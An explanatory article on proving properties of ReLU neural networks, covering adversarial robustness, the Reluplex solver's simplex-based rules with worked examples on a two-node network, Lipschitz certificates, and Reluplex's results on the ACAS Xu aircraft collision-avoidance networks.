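# Verifying neural networks with Reluplex-style solvers and Lipschitz-based robustness certificates

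## Networks, perturbations and what counts as a proof

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including untested inputs. Most work in the field concerns robustness, which means that a small change to the input does not change the output. Albarghouthi (2021) gives a practical reason for this focus in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Nobody can define mathematically what it means for an image to show a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats. But we can state mathematically that two nearly identical images should receive the same label, and then prove or refute it.

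### The network and its scores

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers made of nodes, each of which holds one number. To compute a node, the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. The activation here is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the ReLU is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. In matrix form, a layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns the vector v into ReLU(Wv + b). The weights and biases are set during training and stay fixed during verification.

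A classifier's last layer usually has no activation function and outputs one score per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, and the margin is that score minus the second-highest. With scores of 4.1, 3.6 and −2, the margin is 0.5. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities, but the conversion preserves their order, so a proof about the label can use the scores directly.

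A very small network will serve as the worked example throughout. It has one input x and two hidden nodes with weights 1 and −1 and no biases, and its output is the sum of the two:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

For positive x the first node is active and the second gives 0; for negative x it is the other way round. The network comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who use it in *Reluplex* to illustrate their solver. (Their text describes the output as identical to the input, which is true only for x ≥ 0. Their equations give |x|, so that an input of −1 produces 1.)

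We can turn this into a classifier with two classes by giving "outer" the score |x| and "inner" the constant score 0.5. The difference between the scores is F(x) = |x| − 0.5. The label is outer when F(x) is positive and inner otherwise, and the size of F(x) is the margin. The label flips at the decision boundary, which lies at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. At x = 1, the margin and the distance to the boundary are both 0.5, but they match only because |x| has slope 1. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the margin at x = 1 to 5 without moving the boundary. A large margin therefore isn't evidence of robustness unless we also know how fast the scores can change.

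### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that has been changed very slightly, and deliberately, so that a network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used optimisation to look for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

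The changes needed to alter a label can be tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a picture by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They explain the effect using a single linear node with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the node's value by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, a hundredth of each pixel's range, the value rises by 0.78. ReLU networks behave linearly enough for the same approach to work on them, using the sign of the gradient instead of the sign of the weight.

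This also explains why random noise is a poor test of robustness. Random shifts mostly cancel, and their expected effect on the node is zero. Szegedy and colleagues tested both kinds of change on a small network for handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused it to misclassify every image in the training set, whereas Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

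Adding more tests still leaves some inputs untested, because the inputs form a continuum and any test set is finite. Before Reluplex, certification work on an airborne collision avoidance system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to show that a neural network version of the system had no faulty behaviour between the tested points.

A deliberate attack is a much stronger test than random sampling, but a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with *SoundnessBench*, a set of 26 networks containing 206 planted adversarial examples. They trained each network to misclassify the planted inputs and to resist attack elsewhere, then discarded every planted example that a stronger attack could find. The remaining examples are known errors that the usual attacks do not find. Because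 these networks are artificial, the result does not show how often ordinary networks contain such errors. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the perturbed inputs that an attack finds, often makes the network harder to fool but does not guarantee robustness.

### What "small" means

To prove anything about small changes, one must first choose how to measure them. The three usual measures are norms of the difference between two inputs:

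- the l_1 norm adds up the absolute changes;
- the l_2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes;
- the l_inf norm is the largest single change.

If one pixel rises by 0.3 and another falls by 0.4, the l_1 distance is 0.7, the l_2 distance is 0.5 and the l_inf distance is 0.4. An l_p ball of radius ε around an input contains every input within distance ε of it. In two dimensions the l_inf ball is a square, the l_2 ball a disc and the l_1 ball a diamond. The network in the running example has only one input, so all three balls are the same interval.

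The choice of norm matters more as the number of inputs grows. Albarghouthi gives the example of adding a single white dot to a black part of an image, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The altered image is at distance 1 from the original in both the l_2 and the l_inf norm. But the l_inf ball of radius 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images, which a network should not label as the original digit, while the l_2 ball of radius 1 allows large changes to only a few pixels. Radii in different norms are therefore not directly comparable. A proof for an l_inf radius ε covers the l_2 ball of the same radius, since the l_2 distance is never smaller than the l_inf distance. A proof for an l_2 radius ε covers only the l_inf ball whose radius is ε divided by the square root of the number of inputs. On a 784-pixel image, an l_2 radius of 1.4 therefore covers an l_inf radius of only 0.05.

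A classifier is ε-locally robust at an input x if every x' within distance ε of x, measured in the chosen norm, receives the same label as x. Equivalently, the score for x's label is higher than every other score at each such x'. The running classifier is locally robust at x = 1 for every ε below 0.5. It is not robust there for ε = 0.6, because x' = 0.45 is within 0.6 of 1 and has the label inner. A counterexample is an input, such as 0.45 here, that satisfies the input conditions but violates the required property.

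A classifier that assigns more than one label cannot be locally robust at every input because, as Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Robustness over all inputs therefore needs a different definition, and several exist.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Its output must meet this standard to count as a proof, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A complete verifier, given enough time, always proves the property or returns a counterexample.

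The running network shows that a sound method can fail to prove a true property. Suppose the task is to prove that N(x) ≤ 1.5 for all x between −1 and 1, which is true because N(x) = |x| is at most 1. A simple method computes a range for each node separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is valid but too wide to prove the property, because the method does not account for the fact that the two nodes are never both positive. If x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 are treated as separate cases, one node is zero in each, so the sum is at most 1 and the property is proved. However, a network with n ReLUs may need up to 2^n such cases.

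An attack fails in the opposite way. A program that runs an attack and answers "robust" whenever the attack finds nothing is right on every robust input, so *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) counts such methods as complete. (The definition above is stricter, since it requires a proof.) But the program is not sound, because on a network from SoundnessBench it would answer "robust" where a counterexample is known to exist. Under the rules of the field's annual competition, set out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

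### Two routes to a proof

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the desired property. The user describes the network as a set of linear equations with one ReLU constraint per hidden node, then adds the permitted inputs and the opposite of the property. Reluplex is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that determines whether all of these constraints can hold at once. If they can, it returns SAT with an input that satisfies them, which is a counterexample to the property. If they can't, it returns UNSAT, and the property holds. For the running classifier at x = 1 with ε = 0.4, the query asks for an x' between 0.6 and 1.4 with |x'| − 0.5 ≤ 0, and the answer is UNSAT. With ε = 0.6 it is SAT. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for linear constraints, with rules for repairing violated ReLU constraints, and it makes a case split only when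 repeated repairs do not settle a node. Katz and colleagues proved the underlying procedure sound and complete, at least for exact arithmetic.

Lipschitz-based certification replaces search with a comparison between the margin at an input and an upper bound on how fast the scores can change anywhere. The output of the running example network never changes by more than its input does, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Since F(1) = 0.5, the score must stay positive at every x' less than 0.5 away from 1, and the label cannot change there. This guaranteed radius is a certificate, and here it equals the true distance to the boundary. If the best available bound had been 2, the guaranteed radius would have been 0.25, which is correct but smaller than the true distance. The networks of Leino and colleagues have an extra output, ⊥, which signals that the margin is too small for the bound to guarantee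 the required radius. The method is sound but not complete, since ⊥ may appear at an input that has no adversarial example nearby.

Reluplex works on a ReLU network as it stands, but each query can take a lot of computation. A Lipschitz bound, once computed, can be used for every input with almost no extra computation. However, ordinary training tends to produce networks whose bounds are far too large to certify anything useful, so one normally has to train the network with the certificate in mind. A third approach, randomized smoothing, labels an input by majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of it, and gives a robustness radius that holds only with a stated probability.

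### Stable is not the same as correct

All of these guarantees concern the label the network predicts. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network mislabels x, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong label to every input within the radius.

A valid certificate can also guarantee a wrong label. Suppose that in the real task "outer" should begin at 0.9, not at 0.5. At x = 1 the running classifier is right, and a certificate of radius 0.4 is valid. But the ball includes x' = 0.8, where the right answer is now inner and the network still gives outer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced such cases for certifiably robust image classifiers by making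 small changes that, according to human labellers, altered the class of the image, while the network provably kept its old label. A larger certified radius is an improvement only as long as the true class stays constant within it, and no solver can check that.

Certified robust accuracy, the usual measure of success, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a robustness certificate at a stated radius. It therefore excludes test inputs that the network misclassifies, even if the wrong label is stable. It cannot detect errors on neighbours of a test input x whose true label differs from that of x, because the test set contains the true label only for x.

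## Encoding a network and running Reluplex

To prove something about a network with Reluplex, we first have to write the question as a list of constraints.

### From a property to a query

Most properties have the form "if the input satisfies P, then the output satisfies Q". The query for a counterexample therefore consists of P, a description of the network, and the negation of Q. Albarghouthi illustrates this with a function that returns its input and the claim that its output is at least 1 whenever the input is within 0.1 of 1. Any x between 0.9 and 1.1 with x < 1 satisfies the query, such as 0.99, so the claim is false.

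The basic form of the solver accepts =, ≤ and ≥ but not < or >. This is enough for robustness, because the negation of "the label's score is higher than the competitor's" is "the competitor's score is at least as high as the label's". But the negation of a property such as N(x) ≤ 1.5 is N(x) > 1.5, which the solver doesn't accept, so we can ask for N(x) ≥ 1.5 instead. UNSAT then proves N(x) < 1.5, which is slightly stronger than the property, but a SAT answer with an output of exactly 1.5 is not a counterexample.

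With more than two classes, the negation contains an "or", because a violation occurs if any other class scores at least as high as the label. The simplest approach is to run one query for each other class. The network is locally robust at that input if every query returns UNSAT, and it is not if any query returns SAT.

The input condition P must also be linear, so it can contain sums of variables multiplied by constants, but not products of variables. An l_inf ball of radius ε around an input c meets this requirement because |x_i − c_i| ≤ ε is the same as c_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ c_i + ε, which is a lower and an upper bound on each x_i. An l_1 ball needs one extra variable t_i for each x_i, with the constraints t_i ≥ x_i − c_i, t_i ≥ c_i − x_i and Σ t_i ≤ ε.

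Reluplex cannot encode an l_2 ball exactly, because the condition Σ(x_i − c_i)² ≤ ε² is quadratic and the solver handles only linear and ReLU constraints. One alternative is to run the query on the l_inf ball of the same radius, which contains the l_2 ball, so a proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one. A SAT answer may not settle the l_2 question, though, because the counterexample may lie in a corner of the l_inf ball, outside the l_2 ball. With 784 inputs, the corners are at an l_2 distance of 28ε from the centre.

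That leaves the network itself. Katz and colleagues split each hidden node into two variables. The backward-facing variable b is the weighted sum that the node receives from the previous layer, and the forward-facing variable f is the value that it passes on. For the running example, with output y, this gives three linear equations and two ReLU constraints:

- b1 = x, b2 = −x and y = f1 + f2
- f1 = ReLU(b1) and f2 = ReLU(b2)

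The encoding grows in proportion to the number of nodes and connections, so even a large network is easy to encode. Only the ReLU constraints make the resulting problem hard to solve, because all the other constraints are linear.

### Solving the linear part with simplex

Without its ReLU constraints, the query is a linear programming problem. Linear programming usually means finding the solution that maximises some quantity, but a verifier needs only a feasible solution, meaning any values that satisfy the constraints. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig developed in 1947, can find one.

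Simplex works on equations between variables, each of which may have a lower and an upper bound. To bring a constraint into this form, the solver introduces a new variable for its weighted sum. The equation b1 = x becomes a1 = −x + b1, with both bounds on a1 set to 0. If the node had a bias of 3, both bounds would be 3. The linear part of the running example becomes:

- a1 = −x + b1
- a2 = x + b2
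- a3 = −f1 − f2 + y

These equations form the tableau. The variables on the left are called basic and those on the right non-basic. The solver keeps a current value for every variable, starting at 0. These initial values satisfy the equations but may not satisfy the bounds. The solver then tries to bring every value within its bounds, using two operations that keep the equations true.

An update changes the value of a non-basic variable. If the variable changes by δ, each basic variable changes by δ times the coefficient in its row, which keeps the equations true. A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one. The solver takes the row x_i = Σ c_j·x_j, solves it for the chosen x_j, and substitutes the result into the other rows:

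x_j = x_i/c_j − Σ (c_k/c_j)·x_k, where the sum runs over every k other than j

(Albarghouthi's general formula has these signs reversed, but the accompanying worked example is correct.) A pivot makes a basic variable non-basic, without changing any values, so that the solver can then update it.

When a basic variable is outside its bounds, the solver searches its row for a non-basic variable that can change, within its own bounds, to reduce the violation, and pivots the two. If the row has no such variable, the constraints are unsatisfiable. In an example from Albarghouthi, the tableau contains the row s3 = −3·s1 − 2·s2, with bounds s1 ≥ 0, s2 ≥ 2 and s3 ≥ 1. The bounds on s1 and s2 limit s3 to at most −4, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and the solver can stop.

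Fixing one variable can push another out of bounds, so a careless implementation could repeat the same steps forever. Bland's rule prevents this by putting the variables in a fixed order and always picking the first one that qualifies. The solver then never returns to an earlier set of basic variables, and because there are finitely many such sets, the procedure ends.

### How SMT solvers handle "or"

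Simplex can only deal with constraints that must all hold together. A ReLU involves a choice: either b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b ≤ 0 and f = 0. SMT solvers usually handle such choices with a scheme called DPLL(T). It combines a SAT engine, which searches for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, with a theory solver, which understands a particular kind of constraint. (DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and T for the theory, which here is linear arithmetic.)

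Albarghouthi gives the example formula x ≥ 10 and (x < 0 or y ≥ 0). The SAT engine replaces the three inequalities with the letters p, q and r, and works only with "p and (q or r)". If it first tries making p and q true, the theory solver checks the corresponding inequalities and rejects the assignment because x cannot be both at least 10 and below 0. The SAT engine then adds the rule "not both p and q" and tries p and r. The theory solver accepts this assignment and returns x = 10, y = 0.

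A theory solver in this scheme has to accept new constraints, check them, return to an earlier state, and explain each contradiction by naming constraints that cannot hold together. Dutertre and de Moura (2006) designed a version of simplex for this purpose in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*. The equations stay fixed throughout the search and only the bounds change, so the solver can backtrack by restoring the old bounds, without pivoting. When a row shows a contradiction, the bounds used in that row explain it, and dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. They report that such minimal explanations had brought dramatic improvements over an earlier solver without them.

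In principle, this is enough to verify a ReLU network. Each ReLU becomes an "or" between its active and inactive states, and the SAT engine tries combinations of these states until simplex finds a feasible one or none remain. But a network with n ReLUs has 2^n combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues found that solvers tend towards this worst case in practice, so the approach works only for very small networks.

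### The rules that Reluplex adds

Reluplex makes the ReLU constraint part of the theory, so the theory solver can work on it directly without handing every choice to the SAT engine. Simplex already allows variables to violate their bounds temporarily. Reluplex also lets a pair (b, f) temporarily violate f = max(0, b), and repairs the pair later. It keeps the simplex operations, replaces the test for success, and adds four rules:

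| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | The pair is violated, b is non-basic and f ≥ 0 | Sets b to the value of f |
| Update_f | The pair is violated and f is non-basic | Sets f to max(0, b) |
| PivotForRelu | b or f is basic | Swaps it with a non-basic variable, so that an update becomes possible |
| ReluSplit | The bounds on b allow both signs | Creates one subproblem with b ≥ 0 and another with b ≤ 0 |
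| ReluSuccess | Every bound and every ReLU constraint holds | Returns SAT with the current values |

The rules do not fix the order in which they are applied. In the implementation by Katz and colleagues, the solver first brings all variables within their bounds and only then repairs a violated ReLU. This repair may push other variables out of bounds again. The solver counts how often it has applied Update_b, Update_f or PivotForRelu to each pair, and splits a ReLU only when its count reaches five, a threshold they chose by experiment.

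Albarghouthi notes that PivotForRelu should not swap b with its own partner f, because a later update to one may then change the other and leave the pair violated. The printed rules allow this swap, which can waste steps.

The other detail, which affects correctness, is that ReluSplit as Katz and colleagues print it changes only a bound on b, so the linear constraints don't force f to equal ReLU(b). The active subproblem also needs the equation f = b, and the inactive one needs f = 0. Albarghouthi's pseudocode and the version of the split in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) include both equations. Without them, the solver cannot prove that the unsatisfiable query below is unsatisfiable.

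Delaying splits helps whether or not a counterexample exists. If one exists, repairs may lead directly to it. If none exists, the solver may find that the linear constraints contradict each other while m ReLUs are still unsplit. The simplex run did not use the ReLU constraints for those m units, so the contradiction holds whatever states they are in, and the single run rules out all 2^m combinations of states.

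For this reason, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) classifies Reluplex as a form of branch and bound, a method that solves an easier, looser version of a problem and divides the problem only if the result is inconclusive. In Reluplex, the looser version is the linear problem without the ReLU constraints that have not been split.

### A satisfiable query, solved without a split

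Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules by asking whether the example network can produce an output between 0.5 and 1 from an input between 0 and 1. The answer should be SAT, because |x| equals x on this range.

The bounds are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1. Both f1 and f2 must be at least 0, b1 and b2 have no bounds, and a1, a2 and a3 must equal 0. The table shows the values after each step.

| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | a1 | a2 | a3 |
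|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot a3 with f1, reset a3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Update_b on the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Pivot a1 with x, reset a1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Pivot a2 with b2, reset a2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

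At the start only y is out of bounds. It is non-basic, so the solver updates it to 0.5. This raises a3 to 0.5, because a3 = −f1 − f2 + y. The solver cannot bring a3 back to 0 by lowering y, which is now at its lower bound. It can raise either f1 or f2, and it chooses f1.

After step 2, every variable is within its bounds, and simplex alone would stop there. But f1 is 0.5 while ReLU(b1) is 0, so the first ReLU constraint does not hold. Update_b raises b1 to 0.5 to match f1, which pushes a1 out of bounds. Step 4 corrects a1 by raising the input x, which pushes a2 out of bounds. Step 5 corrects a2 by lowering b2 to −0.5. The second ReLU constraint still holds, since ReLU(−0.5) = 0.

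ReluSuccess now applies, and the solver returns SAT with x = 0.5 and y = 0.5. Running the network on 0.5 confirms the answer. The solver never had to decide whether a ReLU was active or inactive, but its choice in step 2 was lucky. If it had raised f2 instead, repairing the second ReLU would have required an input of −0.5, which is outside the bounds, and the search would have taken longer.

### An unsatisfiable query, solved with one split

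Now let the input range from −1 to 1 and ask whether the output can be at least 1.5. This query checks the property N(x) ≤ 1.5, which is true, though computing a separate range for each node could not prove it.

Suppose the solver uses only simplex steps and repairs, and starts as before. It raises y to 1.5, then f1 to 1.5, and then b1 to match. Since x cannot exceed 1, simplex has to bring b1 back down to 1. The solver arrives at x = 1, b1 = 1, b2 = −1 and y = 1.5, with all variables within their bounds. From there, one possible series of repairs goes as follows:

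| | f1 | ReLU(b1) | f2 | ReLU(b2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After repairing the first ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After repairing the second ReLU | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two hidden nodes must contribute 1.5 in total, but the first can contribute at most 1 and the second nothing. Each repair shifts the missing 0.5 to the other node, and the third line is identical to the first. Without splits, the solver could repeat this forever, but the limit of five ends the loop. The first ReLU has already had one Update_b, and each pass adds a PivotForRelu and an Update_f, so its count reaches five on the second pass and the solver splits it.

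In the active subproblem, b1 ≥ 0 and f1 = b1. Since b1 = x, the input lies between 0 and 1. Then b2 = −x is at most 0, so f2 = 0. The output y = f1 + f2 = x is therefore at most 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5.

In the inactive subproblem, b1 ≤ 0 and f1 = 0. The input lies between −1 and 0, so b2 = −x is at least 0 and f2 = −x. The output y = −x is again at most 1. Neither subproblem has a solution, so the answer is UNSAT.

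The network has two ReLUs, so there are four combinations of states, but splitting one ReLU also settled the other. The example also shows why ReluSplit needs its extra equations. If the active subproblem added only the bound b1 ≥ 0, the values in the first line of the table would still satisfy every linear constraint, even though f1 is 1.5 and b1 is 1. Splitting the second ReLU in the same way would not rule out these values either, because b2 is −1 and already satisfies b2 ≤ 0.

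### Bound tightening

Throughout the search, Reluplex systematically uses bounds on some variables to derive bounds on others, as the argument inside each subproblem did. For a row x_i = Σ c_j·x_j, x_i is smallest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its lower bound and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its upper bound. If this value is higher than the current lower bound on x_i, the solver uses it as the new lower bound. Upper bounds work the same way with the roles reversed. The derivation uses only bounds, so the result is valid whatever the variables' current values are.

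A tighter bound can determine whether a ReLU is active or inactive without a split. The ReLU must be active if the lower bound on b or f is above 0, and inactive if the upper bound on b is below 0. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a node that computes b = 2·i2 + i3 from two inputs between 0 and 1. Since b can never be negative, the solver can replace f = ReLU(b) with f = b from the start.

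A solver can also propagate bounds backwards from the required output, which makes even the single split unnecessary in the unsatisfiable query above. The inputs to both nodes are at most 1, so f1 and f2 are at most 1. The query requires f1 + f2 ≥ 1.5, so f1 and f2 must each be at least 0.5, and both ReLUs must be active. But b1 = x and b2 = −x cannot both be positive. Propagating bounds forwards from the input could not find this contradiction because it did not use the constraint y ≥ 1.5.

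This reasoning can fail on a slightly larger network. Adding two copies of the running network together gives four ReLUs that compute 2|x|. Suppose we require an output of at least 2.5 from the same inputs, although the true maximum is 2. The bounds allow any three nodes to contribute up to 3 in total, so the fourth must contribute at least −0.5. ReLU outputs are never negative, so this tightens no bounds, and the solver has to split. If it makes one ReLU active, x must be at least 0, which determines the states of the other three and limits the output to 2. The inactive case is symmetric.

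Splitting and tightening therefore work best together. Each split narrows some bounds, and tightening carries the effect through the rest of the network. On the networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues often saw tightening settle all the remaining ReLUs once the solver had split about 10% of them. Tightening takes time, and ordinary simplex programs use it sparingly. Reluplex tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot and goes through the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues judged the extra time worthwhile because every settled ReLU removes a possible split.

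They also describe a shortcut for ReLUs that are almost settled. If the lower bound on b is a tiny negative number, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. This excludes a few inputs. Any counterexample the solver then finds is genuine, but an UNSAT answer doesn't cover the excluded inputs, so the solver would have to check those before reporting that the property holds.

### Conflict analysis and back-jumping

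If tightening produces a lower bound that is higher than the upper bound for the same variable, the current subproblem has no solution. If the solver has made no splits, the whole query is UNSAT. Otherwise, the solver has to go back and try another case.

If the most recent splits had nothing to do with a contradiction, the solver can skip past them to an earlier split that did. This is called back-jumping. Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that has made eight nested splits and finds a conflict that results directly from the fifth. Trying the other cases of splits eight, seven and six would only lead to the same conflict, so the solver can discard all three and go straight to the other case of the fifth.

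For instance, suppose the running network is part of a larger network. The solver makes the running network's first ReLU active, splits seven ReLUs elsewhere, and only then derives that y cannot reach 1.5. The contradiction follows from x ≤ 1, y ≥ 1.5 and the choice to make the first ReLU active. The seven later splits do not contribute to it, so back-jumping avoids searching up to 2^7 = 128 combinations of their states.

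To do this, the solver must know which splits a contradiction depends on. It can find them from the explanations of Dutertre and de Moura, because every bound in an explanation comes either from the original query or from particular splits. A solver can also store a conflict clause, a new rule that forbids the contradictory combination of ReLU states for the rest of the search. Isac and colleagues do this in PICID, which combines a modern SAT engine with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. When PICID proves a subproblem unsatisfiable, it works backwards through the proof and discards the derived bounds that the proof did not need, since a clause with fewer splits rules out more of the search.

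### Soundness, completeness and termination

A SAT answer from Reluplex is easy to justify. Pivots rewrite the equations without changing their solutions, updates keep the equations true, and the solver never loosens a bound, so values that satisfy the final equations and bounds also satisfy the original ones. ReluSuccess checks every ReLU constraint directly. The user can also confirm the answer by running the network on the returned input.

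Justifying an UNSAT answer takes a longer argument, because there is no input to test. Katz and colleagues suppose that a solution to the query exists and follow it through the search. Pivots and updates do not change any bounds, so they cannot exclude it. Tightening cannot exclude it either, since each new bound follows from equations and bounds that the solution satisfies. At a split, the solution's value of b is either at least 0 or at most 0, and the solution satisfies the extra equation in the corresponding subproblem because it obeys the ReLU constraint. It therefore belongs to at least one of the two subproblems. Simplex cannot find a subproblem infeasible if it contains a solution, so at least one subproblem always remains open, and the solver can return UNSAT only if no solution exists.

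The completeness proof uses a strategy that always produces an answer. The solver first splits all n ReLUs, which leaves at most 2^n subproblems. Each subproblem fixes every ReLU to either f = b or f = 0, so it is purely linear, and simplex with Bland's rule decides it in finitely many steps. Reluplex is designed to avoid this brute-force enumeration, but the strategy shows that its rules are sufficient to settle any query.

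The solver also terminates when it delays splits. Each call to simplex takes finitely many steps. The solver repairs each ReLU at most a fixed number of times before splitting it, and the split makes the ReLU's constraint linear, so it needs no more repairs. The solver never splits the same ReLU twice along a branch, so the search tree is finite, although it can be far too large to search in practice.

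The simplex part of the argument also has a machine-checked proof. *An Incremental Simplex Algorithm with Unsatisfiable Core Generation* (Marić, Spasić and Thiemann, 2025) uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify that the version of simplex in most modern SMT solvers always terminates with a correct answer. This proof does not cover the ReLU rules or the Reluplex program. The program uses rounded floating-point numbers, whereas the proofs by Katz and colleagues assume exact ones.

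## What Reluplex proved about the aircraft networks, and why verification is hard

In a 2017 study, Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The running times they reported are now outdated, but the ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks in the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

### The aircraft networks

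ACAS Xu advises an aircraft, the ownship, on whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. The original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concern that the table was too large for certified avionics hardware. A set of 45 neural networks that approximates the table needs less than 3 MB.

The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the ownship, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest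 score, unlike most classifiers, which select the highest.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Earlier dedicated tools had verified only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems. They used two of the networks and eight simple queries about whether a certain output could reach a certain value. Every solver had four hours per query.

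| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

The Reluplex paper attributes the SMT solvers' poor results to their slow exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi quickly solved the problems that needed no case splits but timed out on the rest.

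The comparison has two weaknesses. All eight queries were satisfiable, so it does not test how well the solvers prove that a property holds. The encoding for Gurobi may also have disadvantaged it. Each ReLU had a variable d that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, with constraints such as f ≤ M·d for a very large constant M. A mixed-integer solver begins by letting d take fractional values, and if M is huge, even a tiny d allows almost any f. A separate, smaller M for each node would have restricted f more tightly.

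### Ten properties of the aircraft networks

The main experiment checked ten properties, some on almost all the networks and some on only one. The times and splits are totals over all the networks with the given result.

| Property | Result (number of networks) | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" is at most 1500 | UNSAT (41), timeout (4) | 109.6 (UNSAT only) | 1,522,384 |
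| 2. In the same situation, "clear" does not have the worst score | UNSAT (1) | 0.1 | 88,388 |
| | SAT (35) | 22.9 | 284,515 |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear" | UNSAT (42) | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship, the advisory is not "clear" | UNSAT (42) | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | UNSAT (1) | 5.4 | 58,914 |
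| 6. If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the advisory is "clear" | UNSAT (1) | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timeout (1) | – | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "clear" or "weak left" | SAT (1) | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9. If the intruder is nearby, the advisory is "strong left" even if the previous one was "weak right" | UNSAT (1) | 27.7 | 227,002 |
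| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear" | UNSAT (1) | 5.5 | 88,520 |

In total, Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The size of the input region seems to greatly affect how long verification takes. Reluplex took about five minutes per network on property 4, which restricts the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and the intruder's direction to within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. It did not finish on property 7, which allows every direction, every relative heading and a wide range of distances and speeds. Katz and colleagues attribute this to both the large region and the particular network.

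Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and on all 36 networks the previous advisory was something other than "clear". This explains why "clear" might not have the best score, but not really why it should have the worst of the five. The solver had found the violations, and people then decided that the property was too strict.

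The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. It confirmed a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations. The plan was to fix the error by retraining the network.

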